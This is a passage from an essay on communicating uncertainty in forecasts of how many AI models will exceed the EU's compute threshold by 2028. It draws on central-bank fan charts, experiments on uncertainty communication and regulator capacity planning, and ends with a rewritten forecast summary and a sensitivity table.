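In April 2026 the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) argued that scenarios can't replace a central forecast because they don't provide "a baseline probability distribution". Taylor also defended the fan chart for reminding people that single-number forecasts are fragile. By November the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again had a central projection, alongside one scenario with higher inflation and one with weaker demand. According to a March review by the BIS (2026), an international organisation of central banks, other central banks have also been adding scenarios to their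 fan charts and discussions of risk.

In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) ran experiments comparing fan charts with dot plots, box plots, speedometers and plain ranges. Both the public and experts understood fan charts well, and fan charts were best at conveying the expected outcome and the uncertainty together. In an earlier summary of the study, McMahon (2025) reports a sample of 300 members of the public and 75 experts for this comparison.

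In a second part, 1,600 people in the UK received forecasts and then learned how inflation had turned out. At first, forecasts without a range kept people's expectations marginally closer to the Bank's. After a forecast turned out wrong, expectations moved away from the Bank's target, but much less among people who had seen a fan chart. McMahon and colleagues call the chart an "insurance policy" for the Bank's reputation. They also found that the public consistently underestimated uncertainty and that fan charts helped people see it more realistically.

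In an earlier laboratory experiment, *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020) found that single-number projections were better at managing inflation expectations and reduced disagreement among participants. That matters for a central bank because expectations of inflation can affect inflation. A compute forecaster has no such reason to make readers agree on one number, and officials who all planned for exactly 165 models would be worse prepared than officials who planned for a range.

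Bernanke's criticism and the experiments are compatible, since people can understand a chart when a researcher shows it to them and still ignore it in a long report. A fan chart seems worth including in the summary of a compute forecast, though its width needs an explanation. The Bank can base the width on two decades of its own errors. Kumar and Manning had to make assumptions about their inputs, and some of these, such as the noise in the growth rate, are as hard to justify as the committee's adjustments. Forecasters should explain in the caption where the width comes from and show their past errors nearby, however few they have.

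Compute forecasters can draw consistent fans for several quantities more easily than the Bank can. In his review, Bernanke noted that consistent fans for several economic variables would require hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical for the Bank. Kumar and Manning's 1,000 runs already produce all their counts together, so the fans for different thresholds are consistent with one another.

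A fan chart still doesn't show how a single run develops. Its upper edge joins the 95th percentiles of separate years, so few runs may follow it all the way, even though it looks like a possible future. The forecaster can add about ten simulated paths as thin lines, chosen at random so that nobody can pick the most dramatic ones. On a web page, the paths can also be animated. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots*, found that people who watched a sequence of random draws were better at judging which of two quantities was likely to be larger than people who saw error bars.

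### Putting the assumptions next to the number

Readers often miss assumptions that appear elsewhere in a report. In August 2022 the Bank of England forecast high inflation and a long recession. The Bank's rules required it to use announced policy, so the forecast assumed that the government would do nothing to help households with high energy prices, although almost everyone expected the government to act. Bernanke concluded that a forecast that doesn't reflect the forecasters' own views should come with explanations "sufficient to penetrate media coverage".

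A compute forecast should state its main assumptions in the same paragraph as the interval. The paragraph has room for only two or three, so the forecaster should choose those that move the ends of the interval most, such as the division of compute between large and small models for a count of models above 10^25 FLOP, or the growth rate for a count above 10^28. The other assumptions can go in an appendix.

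A report should state which way each assumption could move the forecast, and by how much. Kumar and Manning warn in their introduction of "limitations resulting from selection effects in the database". A reader can't tell whether the true count is likely to be higher or lower, although they explain later that missing models make the median too low. It would be more useful to write that one possible correction, giving more compute to smaller models, raises the forecast from 165 to 359. The verbal warning also resembles the kind of statement that lowered trust most in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

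People copy charts without the surrounding text, so captions should include the assumptions too. Epoch AI does this well in the captions to its charts of projected counts, listing the inputs that the 80% bands cover and warning that the counts leave out many models further from the frontier. The bands could still mislead someone who skips the caption, because shading around a line usually represents all of the uncertainty. A label on the band, such as "80% interval if investment follows this scenario", would be harder to miss.

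### What a wide interval is good for

Officials sometimes complain that a range of 100 to 300 models is too wide to use. *Graininess of judgment under uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) found that people often prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a much wider one that contains it. This preference can be reasonable in conversation, where a narrow answer that is slightly wrong may still be informative, but it is riskier for someone who has to hire staff or write a budget.

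Suppose a regulator has to decide in advance how many models it will have the staff to supervise. Let $c$ be the cost of having capacity for one model that never appears, and $m$ the cost of lacking capacity for one that does. The regulator should add capacity until the chance that it has enough reaches

$$P(\text{count} \le N) = \frac{m}{m+c},$$

where $N$ is the number of models it can supervise. If the two costs are equal, the right capacity is the median. The more expensive a shortage is, the further up the distribution the regulator should go:

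| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Percentile to plan for | Capacity for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 165 models |
| 3 times | 75th | about 213 |
| 9 times | 90th | about 267 |
| 19 times | 95th | 306 |

Staffing for the 95th percentile makes sense if failing to supervise a model is 19 times as bad as having spare capacity for one. That could be true of checks on dangerous capabilities, but it is unlikely for routine paperwork, which can wait a few months. The regulator needs to see the upper part of the distribution to staff these two kinds of work differently.

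A falsely narrow interval would harm planning here. If the forecaster had published 150 to 180 models to seem more useful, a regulator planning for the 95th percentile would have prepared for 180. If the wider forecast is right, the chance of a shortage would then be about 41% instead of 5%. The error could also go the other way. A reader who accepts the earlier estimates of how much Kumar and Manning's interval should widen would plan for between 370 and 500 models.

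A regulator doesn't have to pay for all this capacity at once. The forecast published in April 2025 had a 95th percentile of 119 models for the end of 2026. A regulator that could hire and train people within a year could have prepared for 119 and then used newer data to plan for 2028. It could also arrange to borrow staff from another agency if the count rose quickly. Such arrangements are more valuable when the interval is wide, because the regulator is more likely to need them.

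Even a wide interval rules out some plans. About 30 models were above the EU threshold in April 2025, and the forecast for 2028 is 103 to 306. A European official could tell from this forecast that an office built for 50 models would be too small by 2028, because even the lower end of the interval is about twice that number.

The complaint is fairer when the decision depends on a level inside the interval. Suppose a regulator can review up to 150 models by hand and would need a new computer system to review more. The range of 100 to 300 isn't enough to decide whether to buy the system, but the simulation gives a probability of about 63% that the count will exceed 150. A forecaster who knows about the decision can publish that probability next to the interval.

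The forecaster should still not widen the interval just to avoid being wrong. An interval of 10 to 3,000 models would almost certainly contain the outcome, but it would be too wide for a regulator to plan with.

### A summary rewritten

This invented summary has several of the faults described above:

> Our simulation shows that over 160 AI models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by 2028, while the number near the frontier will stay at 14–16 a year. These figures could be somewhat higher or lower.

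"Over 160" sounds like a minimum, although it is close to the median. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year. The range of 14 to 16 looks like an interval, and the last sentence tells readers nothing about how wrong the numbers could be. Here is a better version, written as if in April 2025:

> We expect that by 31 December 2028 developers will have released about 165 AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. About 30 exist today. Our 90% interval is 100 to 300 models, so we see about a 1 in 20 chance of more than 300. This forecast assumes that computing power for AI grows about 4.1x a year. If it grows 4.85x a year, the median rises to about 195 models and the top of the interval to about 360. Our data also leave out many smaller models. One possible correction raises the median to about 360 and the interval to roughly 200 to 640. We expect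 about 15 new models in 2028 to come within a factor of ten of that year's largest, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35.

The new version is more than three times as long, but an official can use it to plan. If there is only room for one sentence, it should be "We expect about 165 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 100 to 300."

A small table can follow for readers who disagree about growth. It uses Kumar and Manning's published reruns and gives the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP, with the 90% interval in brackets:

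| Central growth rate of compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7x a year | 71 (45 to 109) | 150 (88 to 268) |
| 4.1x a year (main forecast) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 4.4x a year | 84 (54 to 128) | 178 (106 to 305) |
| 4.85x a year | 90 (59 to 146) | 195 (115 to 363) |

The table needs a note explaining that the rows are alternative assumptions and that each interval also allows for some variation around its growth rate. The upper end for 2028 is slightly lower at 4.4x growth than at 4.1x, although faster growth should raise it. The note should add that a difference this small is probably due to the random draws.
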